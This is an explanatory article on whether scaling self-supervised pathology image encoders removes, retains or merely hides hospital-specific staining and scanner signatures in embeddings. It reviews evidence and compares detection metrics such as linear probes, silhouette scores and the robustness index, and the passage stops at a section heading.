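# Does scaling up medical image encoders remove hospital signatures or hide them?

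## What is a site signature, and why was scale expected to remove it?

A site signature is the set of technical traces in a medical image that reveal which hospital, laboratory or tissue bank prepared and scanned it. The traces come from chemicals, blades and cameras, and do not indicate whether the patient is ill. They matter because software built to recognise cancer can learn to recognise the hospital instead.

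Most of the research comes from digital pathology, where doctors and software examine digital scans of stained tissue. A scan of one glass slide is called a whole-slide image, or a slide for short. A slide is too large for a neural network to process whole, so software cuts it into small square tiles. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) cut each lymph-node slide into several thousand tiles of 256 by 256 pixels.

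An encoder is a pretrained network that turns a tile, or a whole slide, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The nine encoders that Kömen and colleagues compared produce embeddings of 384 to 2,048 numbers. No single number has an assigned meaning, but tiles that the network treats as alike get similar embeddings. A team that wants a tumour detector can leave the encoder unchanged and train a small predictor, called the downstream model, on the embeddings. This takes far fewer labelled examples than training a network from scratch, which is useful because labelled slides are scarce. An encoder that serves many such tasks is called a pathology foundation model.

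The encoder usually learns by self-supervised pretraining. Typically, software makes two altered views of one tile (cropped, flipped, recoloured) and adjusts the network until both views produce similar embeddings. This requires no labels from pathologists, so developers can use every slide in an archive. The encoders compared by Kömen and colleagues were pretrained on anywhere from about 6,000 to 1.5 million slides, and have between 11 million and 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

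### From biopsy to pixels

For a breast biopsy, the differences between medical centres start in the operating room. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists surgical technique among their causes. The laboratory then either freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin wax. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) point out in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that each method leaves its own artefacts.

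Next, a technician cuts a thin section, whose thickness varies between laboratories. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) used two slides from each of 2,875 bowel-cancer patients, one with a 4-micrometre section stained by a British laboratory and the other with a 5-micrometre section stained in Norway. Thicker sections tend to look darker because they hold more material for the dye to colour.

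The dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Their colour and strength depend on the recipe and on how long the tissue sits in each bath. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) lists reagent concentration and batch effects as further causes of variation, so one laboratory's slides can also change in appearance over time. Finally, a scanner photographs the slide. Its calibration, resolution and magnification affect the pixels, as does file compression.

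Hospitals also treat patients who differ biologically, and Howard and colleagues count those differences as part of the signature. Here the term covers only the technical differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) similarly separates biological features, which reflect the patient's true condition, from confounding features, which come from staining, equipment, image processing and noise. The two are harder to separate in real data. Kömen and colleagues matched their hospitals on organ and disease but still conceded that unknown biological differences might explain some of what they measured.

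### How the problem came to light

Many pathology networks have been trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of over 20,000 slides from 24 tumour types, contributed by more than 140 institutions. Howard and colleagues trained a network to identify the institution that had submitted each slide, using data from over 3,000 patients across six cancer types.

They scored the network by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random slide from the right site above a random slide from elsewhere. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The averages ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear-cell kidney cancer. A second network, given only the patients' clinical characteristics, averaged 0.623. Differences between patient populations therefore reveal something about the site, but far too little to explain the first network's scores.

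A small simulation supports this. The team took breast-cancer slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, and raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 patients' slides by at most 5 per cent. A network identified those 23 among 69 patients with an AUROC of 1.00.

The standard remedy was colour normalisation, in which software recolours every image to match a reference. This reduced site prediction only modestly. The average AUROC stayed above 0.850 for every normalisation method in every cancer type, and prediction remained better than chance even after images were converted to greyscale. Texture seems to explain this. Normalisation can align simple colour statistics, such as the average amount of red, but it barely changed the measures of texture, which describe how neighbouring pixels relate to one another. In breast cancer, those texture measures still differed between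 sites more than any simple colour statistic did. Laboratories cannot simply equalise texture as well because, as Howard and colleagues note, it is closely tied to the tumour's biology.

Howard and colleagues then tested how much the signature had inflated published accuracy. The usual test is cross-validation, which splits the patients into three parts, trains the network on two, tests it on the third, and rotates. In an ordinary split, each hospital has patients in all three parts, so the training images include the test hospitals' staining. Howard and colleagues compared this with a split that kept all of a hospital's patients in one part. Across 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features, AUROC fell by 0.069 on average, and by 0.291 in the worst case. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under the ordinary split, 20 were no longer detectable under the second.

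When the data were split by site, predictions of tumour grade and the main breast-cancer subtypes, which a pathologist can see, mostly held up. Prediction of genetic ancestry in breast cancer dropped from 0.798 to 0.507, about chance level. The University of Chicago was the only site in that collection where most patients had African ancestry, and networks trained with the ordinary split more often mislabelled tiles from its European-ancestry patients as African. That check included only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry, so it illustrates the mechanism but is too small to measure it well. Some of the overall decline may have other causes. A split by site can erase a true association that exists at only one hospital, and some of the mutations were rare enough for the scores to vary by chance.

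Howard and colleagues trained their network to identify the site. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) showed that embeddings contain site information even without such training. The study compared DenseNet121, trained on photographs of everyday objects, with KimiaNet, which has the same design but was further trained to classify cancer types in TCGA. Among the 24 largest contributors, a small classifier identified the site correctly 70 per cent of the time from DenseNet121's embeddings and 86 per cent from KimiaNet's. Fifty-seven of the 141 sites had contributed only one cancer type, so features that identified the site could often help KimiaNet predict the cancer type during training.

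### When a signature does harm

Suppose hospital A is a referral centre where 80 per cent of slides show cancer, hospital B is a screening centre where 20 per cent do, and the two stain their slides different shades of pink. Given 100 slides from each, a predictor that labels every slide with A's shade cancerous and every slide with B's shade healthy is right on 160 of 200, or 80 per cent, without using any information about the cells. It will be just as accurate on new slides from the same two hospitals, but at a third hospital that stains like A and has B's cancer rate, it will be right only 20 per cent of the time.

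If both hospitals had cancer in half of their slides, the shade of pink would be right half of the time, and training would give the predictor no reason to use it. The signature would be just as visible and would do no damage as a shortcut, meaning a substitute for tissue biology in predicting the label. Damage of this kind takes two ingredients: a readable signature, and a correlation between site and label. (Image search is an exception. A tool that retrieves the most similar embeddings can return slides from the same hospital in place of slides with the same disease, whatever the cancer rates.)

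Kömen and colleagues tested the two-hospital case on real tissue. The slides came from CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients at Radboud University Medical Center and University Medical Center Utrecht. Each training set had 30,000 tiles, split equally between the hospitals and between tumour and normal tissue. The sets ranged from balanced, with tumour tiles drawn equally from both hospitals, to fully lopsided, with every tumour tile from Radboud and every normal tile from Utrecht. The test tiles always had the opposite arrangement, with tumour from Utrecht and normal tissue from Radboud. Linear classifiers on the encoders' embeddings scored above 90 per cent after balanced training but did worse than chance after fully lopsided training.

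That last result is dramatic, but the test was a bit unfair. Hospital and disease matched exactly in the training data, so the classifier had no way to learn which one it was meant to detect. The milder mixture gives stronger evidence of a problem. With 12,500 of Radboud's 15,000 tiles showing tumour, and the reverse at Utrecht, a rule based on the hospital alone is right 83 per cent of the time. The balanced set showed that a rule based on tissue can do better, yet accuracy on the test tiles still dropped significantly. Kömen and colleagues suggest that classifiers favour features that are easy to extract, even when others predict better.

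Hospitals do not produce balanced data. In the TCGA breast-cancer collection, Howard and colleagues found that receptor status, TP53 mutation and three-year progression-free survival all varied significantly by site. De Jong and colleagues write that, as a consequence, patients could receive different diagnoses and treatment because of irrelevant technical differences between images.

### The case for scale

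An encoder trained on slides from only one laboratory can't learn that the laboratory's shade of purple is incidental. If it sees the same kinds of tumour from a hundred laboratories, the shade varies while the tumour stays constant, so the encoder should learn to rely on the tumour. Pretraining that recolours tiles and trains the encoder to give the different versions similar embeddings should also make it less sensitive to colour. In other fields, self-supervised models trained on varied data had proved more robust in some settings. Kömen and colleagues tested the strongest form of this hope, that such encoders might be "fully immune to data biases".

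Others hold a milder version of this view themselves. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, reason that pathology encoders can be expected to cope better with stain and scanner changes than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, because their pretraining collections come from multiple centres. They add that an independent benchmark still found performance varying appreciably across sites. The review *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* lists robustness to staining protocols and scanners among the practical advantages of foundation models, without a similar caveat, and says that this robustness reduces the need for frequent revalidation. If the expectation is wrong, revalidating less often is risky, because revalidation at a new hospital is one of the few occasions on which a shortcut would show.

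*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, comes closer to evidence, concluding that two recent encoders represent biological signal more strongly than staining and scanning differences. But even its best models lost 6 to 10 per cent in accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. Henriksen and colleagues write that the expectation that scale would remove site signatures explains much of the interest in foundation models, and report that their own results challenge it.

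Part of the disagreement is about what "robust" means. A prediction can survive a change of laboratory although the embedding still identifies the laboratory.

### Removal, retention, concealment

Removal means that nobody can recover the site from an embedding better than chance once the biology is balanced across sites. Without that balance, differences between patients alone would let a classifier beat chance, as the 0.623 from clinical characteristics suggests. If larger pretraining leads to removal, a classifier choosing between two equally represented hospitals should be right half of the time. The lopsided mixtures in the CAMELYON16 experiment should also stop mattering, because an embedding with no site information would leave only tissue to learn from. De Jong and colleagues doubt that complete removal is feasible.

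Under retention, the site stays recoverable even if the encoder gets better at its medical tasks. Both can happen because a richer description of a tile can include more about the tumour and the stain. Newer encoders should then score higher on cancer detection, but classifiers should still be able to identify the hospital, and unbalanced training data should still cause errors, though perhaps smaller ones. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* concludes that adequate pretraining "reduces, but does not eliminate" sensitivity to staining, which is consistent with retention.

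A site signature is hidden when the site is still recoverable, or usable as a shortcut, but the usual checks no longer show it. Colour normalisation is a small-scale precedent. When Howard and colleagues mapped the breast-cancer slides by what their site-predicting network had computed, the map showed a visible gradient from purple to pink. After normalisation, Christiana Healthcare was still the most separable hospital on the map, but the gradient was much less clear, and someone judging by eye might have concluded that the problem was solved.

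If scaling hides hospital signatures without removing them, the tests should give conflicting results. With each generation of encoders, plots of the embeddings would look better mixed and accuracy on familiar hospitals would rise. But a predictor trained on data in which hospital and disease are correlated would still fail on data where that correlation is reversed.

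## How can one tell whether a signature is gone or only less visible?

Researchers use six main tests for site signatures, and two of them can give conflicting results for the same embedding. Some tests measure whether anyone can recover the site at all, while others measure how strongly the site affects which embeddings lie close together. An encoder can do well on the second kind even when researchers can still identify the hospital from its embeddings almost every time.

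### Predicting the site

The most direct test is the linear probe. A researcher labels frozen embeddings with their sites and trains a linear classifier to predict the site from a weighted sum of the numbers in each embedding. The researcher then tests the classifier on tiles that were not in its training data.

Kömen and colleagues did this with the CAMELYON16 lymph nodes and with squamous lung cancers from five TCGA sites, using about 50,000 tiles per site. They put all of a patient's tiles in either the training data or the test data, because a classifier could otherwise score well by recognising individual slides. The probe was almost perfect on the lymph nodes. On the lung cancers, where guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time, its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent for most encoders.

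If the biology is balanced across sites, a high score proves that the embedding contains a site signature, though not that a downstream model will use it. The classifier can score low even when a signature is present, since it may have had too few examples, or the sites may differ in a way that no weighted sum can capture (one laboratory's embeddings might be more spread out than another's, with the same average). Anyone claiming that the signature is gone should therefore try more flexible classifiers too.

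Nearest-neighbour prediction uses no learned weights. For each tile, software finds the *k* closest embeddings, usually by cosine distance, and predicts the most common site among them. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two embeddings, not their length. Every dimension contributes to the distance, so the site affects the prediction only as far as it stands out from everything else that varies between tiles. The method therefore tests how prominent the signature is, which also matters for image search and clustering because they rely on distance.

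Kömen and colleagues ran this test alongside the linear probe, along with a simpler one that assigns each tile to the site with the nearest average embedding. Both distance-based tests identified the site less often than the probe, though still in over 75 per cent of lung-cancer tiles for most encoders. After colour normalisation, accuracy dropped on every test, but more on the distance-based ones. The probe's accuracy still exceeded 97 per cent on the lymph nodes and 80 per cent on the lung cancers for most encoders. Kömen and colleagues infer that normalisation alters the dominant parts of the signature and leaves subtler ones that a probe can still detect.

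They also measured distances directly from one tumour tile to tiles from the same slide, from other slides at the same hospital, and from the other hospital. Tumour tiles from the other hospital were about as far from the starting tile as normal tiles from its own hospital.

Neighbours can also show whether the site is causing mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified tiles by cancer type from their nearest neighbours, then looked at the neighbours whose labels had led to a wrong answer. They did this only for breast and colon cancer, for which they had slides from all five of their centres. If the centre made no difference, about one in five of these misleading neighbours should have come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. The share was higher for every encoder, and for the worst it exceeded 95 per cent among the closest neighbours. The tiles that a linear classifier got wrong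 were also more often the ones that neighbour voting had got wrong because of the centre. This suggests that the centre still had some effect on the linear classifier, even though such a classifier can learn to ignore the dimensions that carry the site.

### Maps and silhouettes

An embedding with 1,000 numbers can't be plotted directly, so papers often show a t-SNE map, in which each embedding is a dot on a page. The method moves the dots until close neighbours in the original space are, as far as possible, close neighbours on the page. It uses no labels, and the researcher colours the dots afterwards, once by disease and once by site.

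A map that splits by hospital is strong evidence of a signature, because the site must be prominent to remain visible in two dimensions. For one encoder, de Jong and colleagues could predict the medical centre almost perfectly from a dot's position alone. A signature may remain even when the hospitals look well mixed, because two dimensions cannot preserve everything that 1,000 contain. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, published two maps of the same lymph-node data. One splits by hospital, while the other splits first into tumour and normal tissue, with a secondary split by hospital still visible.

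The silhouette score replaces visual judgement with a number. For one point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and *b* its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the researcher averages it over all points. With sites as the groups, a value near 1 means that the sites form separate clusters, and a value near 0 means that they overlap.

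Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, tested eight encoders for hospital signatures on 621 skin-tumour slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. They averaged the tile embeddings of each slide, made a t-SNE map of the averages and computed the silhouette on the map. The encoders scored between 0.028 and 0.686. The method needs no disease labels, but this means a difference in the two hospitals' mix of tumours can affect the score. Because the silhouette is computed from the map, it also can't detect anything that the map has lost.

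A low silhouette score can mislead even without a map. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, studied its use on measurements of gene activity in single cells, where laboratories also leave technical traces. The formula compares each group only with its *nearest* neighbour. Suppose four hospitals form two overlapping pairs, and the pairs lie far apart. Every hospital overlaps with one other, so the score is near 0, even though the pairs are easy to tell apart. In one real dataset with this structure, embeddings with stronger technical effects got better silhouette scores than better-corrected ones. This evidence comes from cells, not slides. The problem cannot arise with only two hospitals, as in the skin-tumour study, but it would matter in a comparison of thirty.

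### Scanning the same tissue twice

All of these tests compare different patients, so some of the difference between sites could be biological. Repeated scans of the same tissue avoid this problem. The main public collection is PLISM, which *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes in detail. Its creators took thin consecutive slices from a block containing 46 types of human tissue, stained them with 13 versions of the haematoxylin and eosin protocol, and scanned each on seven scanners. Software aligned the resulting 91 slides so that the same 16,278 locations can be compared on all of them.

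One measure is the cosine similarity between two embeddings of the same location, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A high average means little without a baseline, because some encoders give all tissue similar embeddings. Retrieval solves this problem by taking a tile from one scan and searching for its counterpart among tiles from another. *Contrastive fine-tuning* uses 256 candidates. The score is how often the right tile ranks first or, in a more lenient version, in the top ten.

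The comparison is cleanest between scanners, because they scan the same glass slide. Comparing stains usually means using neighbouring slices of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells, so some of the difference comes from the tissue itself. This may partly explain why *HERO* (2026), which introduces an encoder of the same name, found that changing the stain moved every encoder's embeddings more than changing the scanner did.

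As *HERO* notes, the PLISM test is narrower than a comparison of medical centres. It leaves out fixation, surgical technique and everything else that differs between hospitals before staining. Perfect retrieval also doesn't mean that the scanner has become unidentifiable. If a scanner shifts every embedding by the same small amount, the right tile will still be the closest match as long as the embeddings of different pieces of tissue are much further apart than that, but a linear probe could still use the shift to identify the scanner.

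### The robustness index

De Jong and colleagues designed the robustness index to compare the influence of biology and site directly. For every tile, software finds the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance. It counts how many have the same biological class as the tile and how many come from the same site, adds up both counts over all tiles, and divides:

*R*₅₀ = (same-class neighbours) / (same-site neighbours)

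The index is above 1 when neighbours share a class more often than they share a site. De Jong and colleagues' data had 20 combinations of cancer type and centre, with 100 tiles in each. Even if every neighbour had the right cancer type and the centres were perfectly mixed, a quarter of neighbours would share the tile's centre by chance, so the index would reach only about 4. De Jong and colleagues overlook these chance matches when they say that the index would go to infinity in an embedding organised entirely by biology and blind to the site. An embedding of pure noise would score about 1, the same as one in which strong biological and site signals are evenly matched.

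The later version comes from PathoROB, a benchmark covering 34 medical centres that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. It counts only the neighbours that distinguish the two influences. Let SO be the number with the same class but another site, and OS the number with another class but the same site. As Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) state it in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, the formula is

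RI = SO / (SO + OS)

with both counts added up over all tiles. It runs from 0, where every informative neighbour matches the site, to 1, where every one matches the biology. Neighbours that share both or neither drop out, because nobody can tell which influence brought them close. Tiles from the same slide don't count as neighbours at all.

Values on the two scales cannot be compared. A 0.9 on the 2025 scale means that site slightly outweighs class, while a 0.9 on the later scale means that nine in ten informative neighbours follow biology. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate-cancer benchmark, cites results on both scales in consecutive paragraphs. It reports that only one encoder scored above 1.0 in the earlier study and that scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 in the later one. A reader could easily conclude that every encoder in the later study fell short of the 1.0 threshold, which doesn't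 apply to the later scale.

No formula converts between the two indices either. If 30 of a tile's 50 neighbours share its class and site, 12 share only its class, 4 share only its site and 4 share neither, the 2025 index is 42/34, or 1.24, and the later one is 12/16, or 0.75. If the first group shrinks from 30 to 10 and the group sharing neither grows from 4 to 24, the later index is still 0.75, but the 2025 index rises to 1.57.

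Even on the later scale, scores from different datasets are hard to compare. In a balanced dataset with two classes, pure noise scores 0.5 if there are two sites but 0.8 if there are five, because most tiles of the same class then come from other sites.

The way PathoROB chooses *k* can also leave most tiles out of the score. It finds the *k* that best predicts biology from neighbours for each encoder, then uses the median for all encoders. In Grisi and colleagues' tests on the lymph-node data, this gave *k* = 11. But a typical tile's nearest informative neighbour ranked about 149th, because the closer ones mostly shared both its class and its site. Tiles with no informative neighbour among the 11 don't affect the score. This excluded between 54 and 90 per cent of tiles, depending on the encoder, and the excluded tiles differed between encoders. The other datasets had much better coverage.

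Grisi and colleagues also object that the index counts neighbours regardless of distance. This objection seems to matter less, because when they weighted neighbours by distance, no encoder's lymph-node score changed by more than 0.07. They then proposed a measure based on distance margins that covers every tile.

Despite these flaws, the robustness index tracks how well encoders cope when site and disease are correlated in the training data. When Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on such data using 20 encoders, those with higher scores lost less accuracy. The rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.92 for tests on familiar sites. The index can also detect a signature that a cluster analysis misses. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* grouped one encoder's lymph-node embeddings into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the medical centres, on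 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fine-tuning reduced the match from 0.46 to 0.01, which is close to chance. But the robustness index on the same data was 0.70 after fine-tuning, so about three in ten informative neighbours still matched the centre and not the disease.

### An example in 1,000 dimensions

A made-up embedding shows how a site can be easy to recover yet barely affect distances. Suppose each tile gets 1,000 numbers, and each number varies randomly between tiles with a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages of two biological classes differ by 6 in one of these numbers, and the averages of two sites differ by 2 in another.

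The best linear classifier for the site ignores 999 dimensions and draws a boundary halfway between the two site averages. Each average is 1 from the boundary, or two standard deviations, so a tile lands on the wrong side only 2.3 per cent of the time. The classifier names the site correctly for 97.7 per cent of tiles. (A real probe has to find the right dimension from examples, so it would do somewhat worse.)

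A distance calculation uses every dimension, so the squared distance between two tiles is the sum of 1,000 squared differences. Random variation contributes 0.5 per dimension on average, or about 500 in total, with a standard deviation of about 22. A difference in site adds 2², or 4, and a difference in class adds 6², or 36. The class difference is larger than the typical variation and clearly affects which tiles end up closest, but the site difference is too small to have much effect.

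With 2,000 such tiles, split equally among the four combinations of class and site, about 60 per cent of a tile's 50 nearest neighbours come from its own site, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The silhouette score by site is about 0.004. A t-SNE map would probably show two clusters, tumour and normal, each containing a mix of both sites.

Now suppose that an earlier encoder had separated the classes by only 2, the same as the sites, and that everything else was identical.

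| | Earlier encoder (classes 2 apart) | Later encoder (classes 6 apart) |
|---|---|---|
| Site named correctly by the best linear classifier | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Neighbours from the same site | about 60% | about 60% |
| Neighbours of the same class | about 60% | about 98% |
| 2025 robustness index | 1.0 | about 1.6 |
| Later robustness index | 0.5 | about 0.98 |

Both versions of the index improve a lot, and the later one comes close to its maximum, even though the site signal has not changed. A rising index can therefore mean that an encoder represents biology more strongly while the hospital remains as easy to identify as before. This still helps anyone searching or clustering images, because biology dominates the embedding.

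The probe is limited too, because it can't distinguish a moderate signature from an overwhelming one once its accuracy is near 100 per cent. If the distance between the sites grew from 2 to 4, its contribution to squared distances would rise from 4 to 16, but the best classifier's accuracy would rise only from 97.7 to just under 100 per cent. Neighbour-based measures are more informative in that range.

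Real encoders can also retain a hospital signature that doesn't dominate the embedding. On Grisi and colleagues' lymph-node data, the encoder Virchow2 had a robustness index of 0.81, yet a vote among a tile's nearest neighbours identified its medical centre with 95.7 per cent accuracy. The two figures are compatible because the vote includes neighbours that share both class and centre, which the index leaves out. Voting also amplifies small imbalances. In the made-up embedding, where only 60 per cent of neighbours share a tile's site, a majority vote among 50 neighbours would still be right roughly nine times in ten.

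The index reflects the influence of the site as well as the strength of the biology. Across the 20 encoders, a higher index went with less accurate neighbour votes for the centre (rank correlation −0.95), while nearly all of the encoders were close to the ceiling in recognising tumour. The index therefore ranks current encoders quite well by how much the site influences their neighbourhoods. It is a poor guide to how far any of them is from removing the signature, since even the least accurate of those votes was right 91 per cent of the time. To show that scale weakens the signature itself, a study would need to find that linear probes identify the centre less accurately as pretraining grows.

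## Why might training on more data preserve site information?

Self-supervised pretraining rewards an encoder for recording which hospital a tile came from, because the two views of a tile that it learns to match always share a stain and a scanner. Adding hospitals to the training data doesn't change this, and may make the hospital more useful for matching views. But an encoder that sees the same tissue under many stains has a better chance of learning to tell tissue and stain apart.

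### One step of DINOv2

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, list DINOv2 as the training method behind three leading pathology encoders: UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, developed it for ordinary photographs. It uses two copies of one network, called the student and the teacher. For a pathology tile, a training step goes roughly like this:

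1. Software cuts several crops from the tile and alters each at random, for example by flipping or recolouring it.
2. The student receives one crop and the teacher another. Each scores its crop against about 128,000 prototypes, which are categories that emerge during training. One prototype might come to match crowded dark nuclei, another pale fat.
3. Software converts the scores into probabilities and adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₛ, where *p*ₜ and *p*ₛ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each prototype.
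4. The teacher's parameters, which are a running average of the student's, move slightly towards the student's new ones.

The two networks could agree perfectly by giving every tile the same scores, which would make the embeddings useless. DINOv2 has two main safeguards against this. Sinkhorn-Knopp centring adjusts the teacher's scores so that the tiles in a batch (the few thousand that the network processes together) spread across the prototypes. The KoLeo penalty grows as embeddings get closer to their nearest neighbours in the batch. Neither safeguard depends on why tiles differ, so a batch can spread out because its tiles show different tissues or because they have different stains.

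Stain and scanner are also unusually reliable clues because they affect every part of a tile. By contrast, two crops of the same tile may contain different cells, and a small crop can miss the tile's only gland.

### What recolouring leaves behind

Randomly altering training images is supposed to make clues about the site less reliable. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) explains that training a network to produce matching outputs for altered views encourages it to ignore the alterations. Cropping and flipping don't change the stain, so developers also alter the colours. *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025) describes an encoder pretrained on about 84 million tiles with random colour shifts, which its developers added to cope with differences between centres.

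Colour shifts change the hue, saturation and brightness of a scan. They hide a difference between hospitals only if they are large enough. If no shift turns hospital A's purple into hospital B's, the encoder can still distinguish the two hospitals.

Correcting colour leaves other traces of the site in an image. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that colour methods don't explicitly address differences in a scanner's optics, resolution, compression or processing software. Recolouring also can't undo fixation artefacts, and it can lighten a thick section but can't separate the overlapping nuclei. Howard and colleagues could predict the site even from greyscale images, so an encoder still has plenty of site information to use.

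Recolouring images more aggressively is risky because the stain's appearance can carry diagnostic information. *TAP-Path* (2026), which adapts a pathology encoder to cancer classification, avoids aggressive recolouring for this reason.

DINOv2 also has a second training task, in which altering colours does little to discourage the network from using them. The student receives a crop with some patches hidden and is trained to predict the teacher's scores for those patches. Both networks work from the same altered crop, so the colour of the visible patches remains a good clue to the hidden ones, however the crop was recoloured.

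### A batch of 1,024 tiles

A simplified task gives a sense of how much the site could help. In contrastive learning, the network receives one view of a tile and has to pick out the other view from a batch of candidates. The usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

−log [ exp(*s*₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ) ]

where *s*₊ is the similarity to the right candidate, the sum runs over the similarities *s*ⱼ to all candidates, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right answer.

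With 1,024 candidates and no information, that probability is 1/1,024 and the loss is log 1,024, or 6.93 nats. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) Suppose the tiles come equally from five sites, and the network can recognise the site but nothing else. It can then rule out four-fifths of the candidates, leaving about 205, which lowers the loss by log 5, or 1.61 nats. With 100 equal sites, only about ten candidates remain and the loss falls by log 100, or 4.61 nats, which is two-thirds of the original loss.

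These figures are illustrative upper bounds that assume every hospital contributes equally and the network can't already find the match by other means. If one hospital supplied half the tiles and 99 others supplied equal shares of the rest, knowing the site would be worth at most 2.99 nats. Still, the calculation shows how adding hospitals can increase the reward for encoding the site.

With DINOv2's loss, the student predicts the teacher's prototypes instead of choosing among the other tiles in the batch. Recognising the hospital can still lower the loss if the prototypes come to differ by hospital. If training divided them evenly among 100 hospitals, recognising the hospital would rule out 99 per cent of them, again lowering the loss by 4.61 nats. But nothing requires such a division, and recognising the hospital wouldn't help if the prototypes were unrelated to it.

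If each batch came from a single site, recognising the site would no longer help in the contrastive task, because all 1,024 candidates would share it. The same should largely hold for DINOv2. Sinkhorn-Knopp centring would spread each hospital's tiles across the prototypes, so training could hardly reserve prototypes for one hospital, and the KoLeo penalty could push embeddings apart only by using differences within the hospital.

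However, removing the reward for a feature doesn't penalise the encoder for keeping it. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves, for an idealised version of the task, that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps a given feature or suppresses it. Training penalises site information only if the two views differ in stain or scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning* uses the repeated scans in PLISM to remove the reward and add the penalty. The network has to match a tile to the same tissue under a different scanner or stain, and all the candidates share that second scanner and stain. This raised the robustness index of all seven encoders tested.

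### Which features survive augmentation

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out mathematically what an encoder should keep. They divide the factors that determine an image into content, which the alterations never change, and style, which they may change. "Content" here has nothing to do with medical importance. If a scanner's compression leaves a trace that survives every alteration, the trace is content.

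Their main theorem concerns an encoder *g* that minimises

E‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̃*)‖² − *H*(*g*(*x*))

where *x* and *x̃* are two views of an image. The first term is the average squared distance between their embeddings. The second, *H*, is entropy, which is high when embeddings spread out evenly. Under the theorem's assumptions, the best encoder keeps all of the content and none of the style. An embedding that depended on style would differ between views, and one that left out some content would spread out less than it could.

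This theorem is probably the best theoretical reason to expect encoders to retain site information. It already assumes unlimited data, so adding slides cannot turn a scanner trace that survives the alterations into style. Only different alterations, or differently chosen pairs of views, can do that. But the theorem also makes strong assumptions. The embedding must have exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors, every style factor must have some chance of changing, and training must find the best possible solution. DINOv2 resembles this set-up because its KoLeo term derives from an entropy estimator, but the proof doesn't cover the full method.

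von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested the idea on computer-generated images of objects from seven classes. When they trained with small crops alone, the embeddings predicted the background's hue perfectly, with a score of 1.00, but scored only 0.14 for the class of the object. With colour distortion added, the score for hue fell to 0.02 and the score for class rose to 1.00. The background is a fair stand-in for a stain, because its colour is visible in nearly every crop while the object may not be. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) similarly concludes that, in photographs, colour can suppress the learning of object class unless augmentation disturbs it.

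Style can remain predictable from embeddings even when augmentation works. In another simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, embeddings explained 7 per cent of the variation in style when it was independent of content, but 80 per cent when style depended on content. A hospital that treats mostly one kind of cancer creates a similar dependence between site and biology, so a test of whether site information has been removed has to balance the biology across sites.

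### Lin and colleagues on the causes

Lin and colleagues suggest two causes for hospital signatures in pathology encoders. Self-supervised training tends to capture all differences between images, whether or not they matter for diagnosis. Developers also combine slides from several institutions because one rarely has enough, which increases the risk that encoders learn differences between institutions.

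To test the first cause, they trained two small networks of the same design on the same TCGA tiles, covering 27 cancer types, one with DINOv2 and the other with cancer-type labels. They then tested whether classifiers could identify the institution from the networks' embeddings of lung and kidney tumours, which neither network had seen in training.

| Training method | Lung, 12 institutions | Kidney, 8 institutions |
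|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (DINOv2) | 79% | 88% |
| Supervised (cancer-type labels) | 68% | 81% |

Since the data and design were the same, the training method probably explains the gap. But the network trained with labels still kept much of the signature, perhaps because the institution is often a clue to the cancer type in TCGA, as it was for KimiaNet.

The experiment provides little evidence about the second cause, since both networks trained on the same institutions. Comparing the three large encoders is also inconclusive. Classifiers identified the lung institutions with 72 per cent accuracy using embeddings from UNI, which was pretrained on slides from three institutions, 59 per cent using Prov-GigaPath (28 institutions) and 52 per cent using Virchow (one institution). The signature was not consistently stronger in encoders trained on more institutions, but the encoders also differ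 in size and number of training slides.

### Hospitals that the encoder never saw

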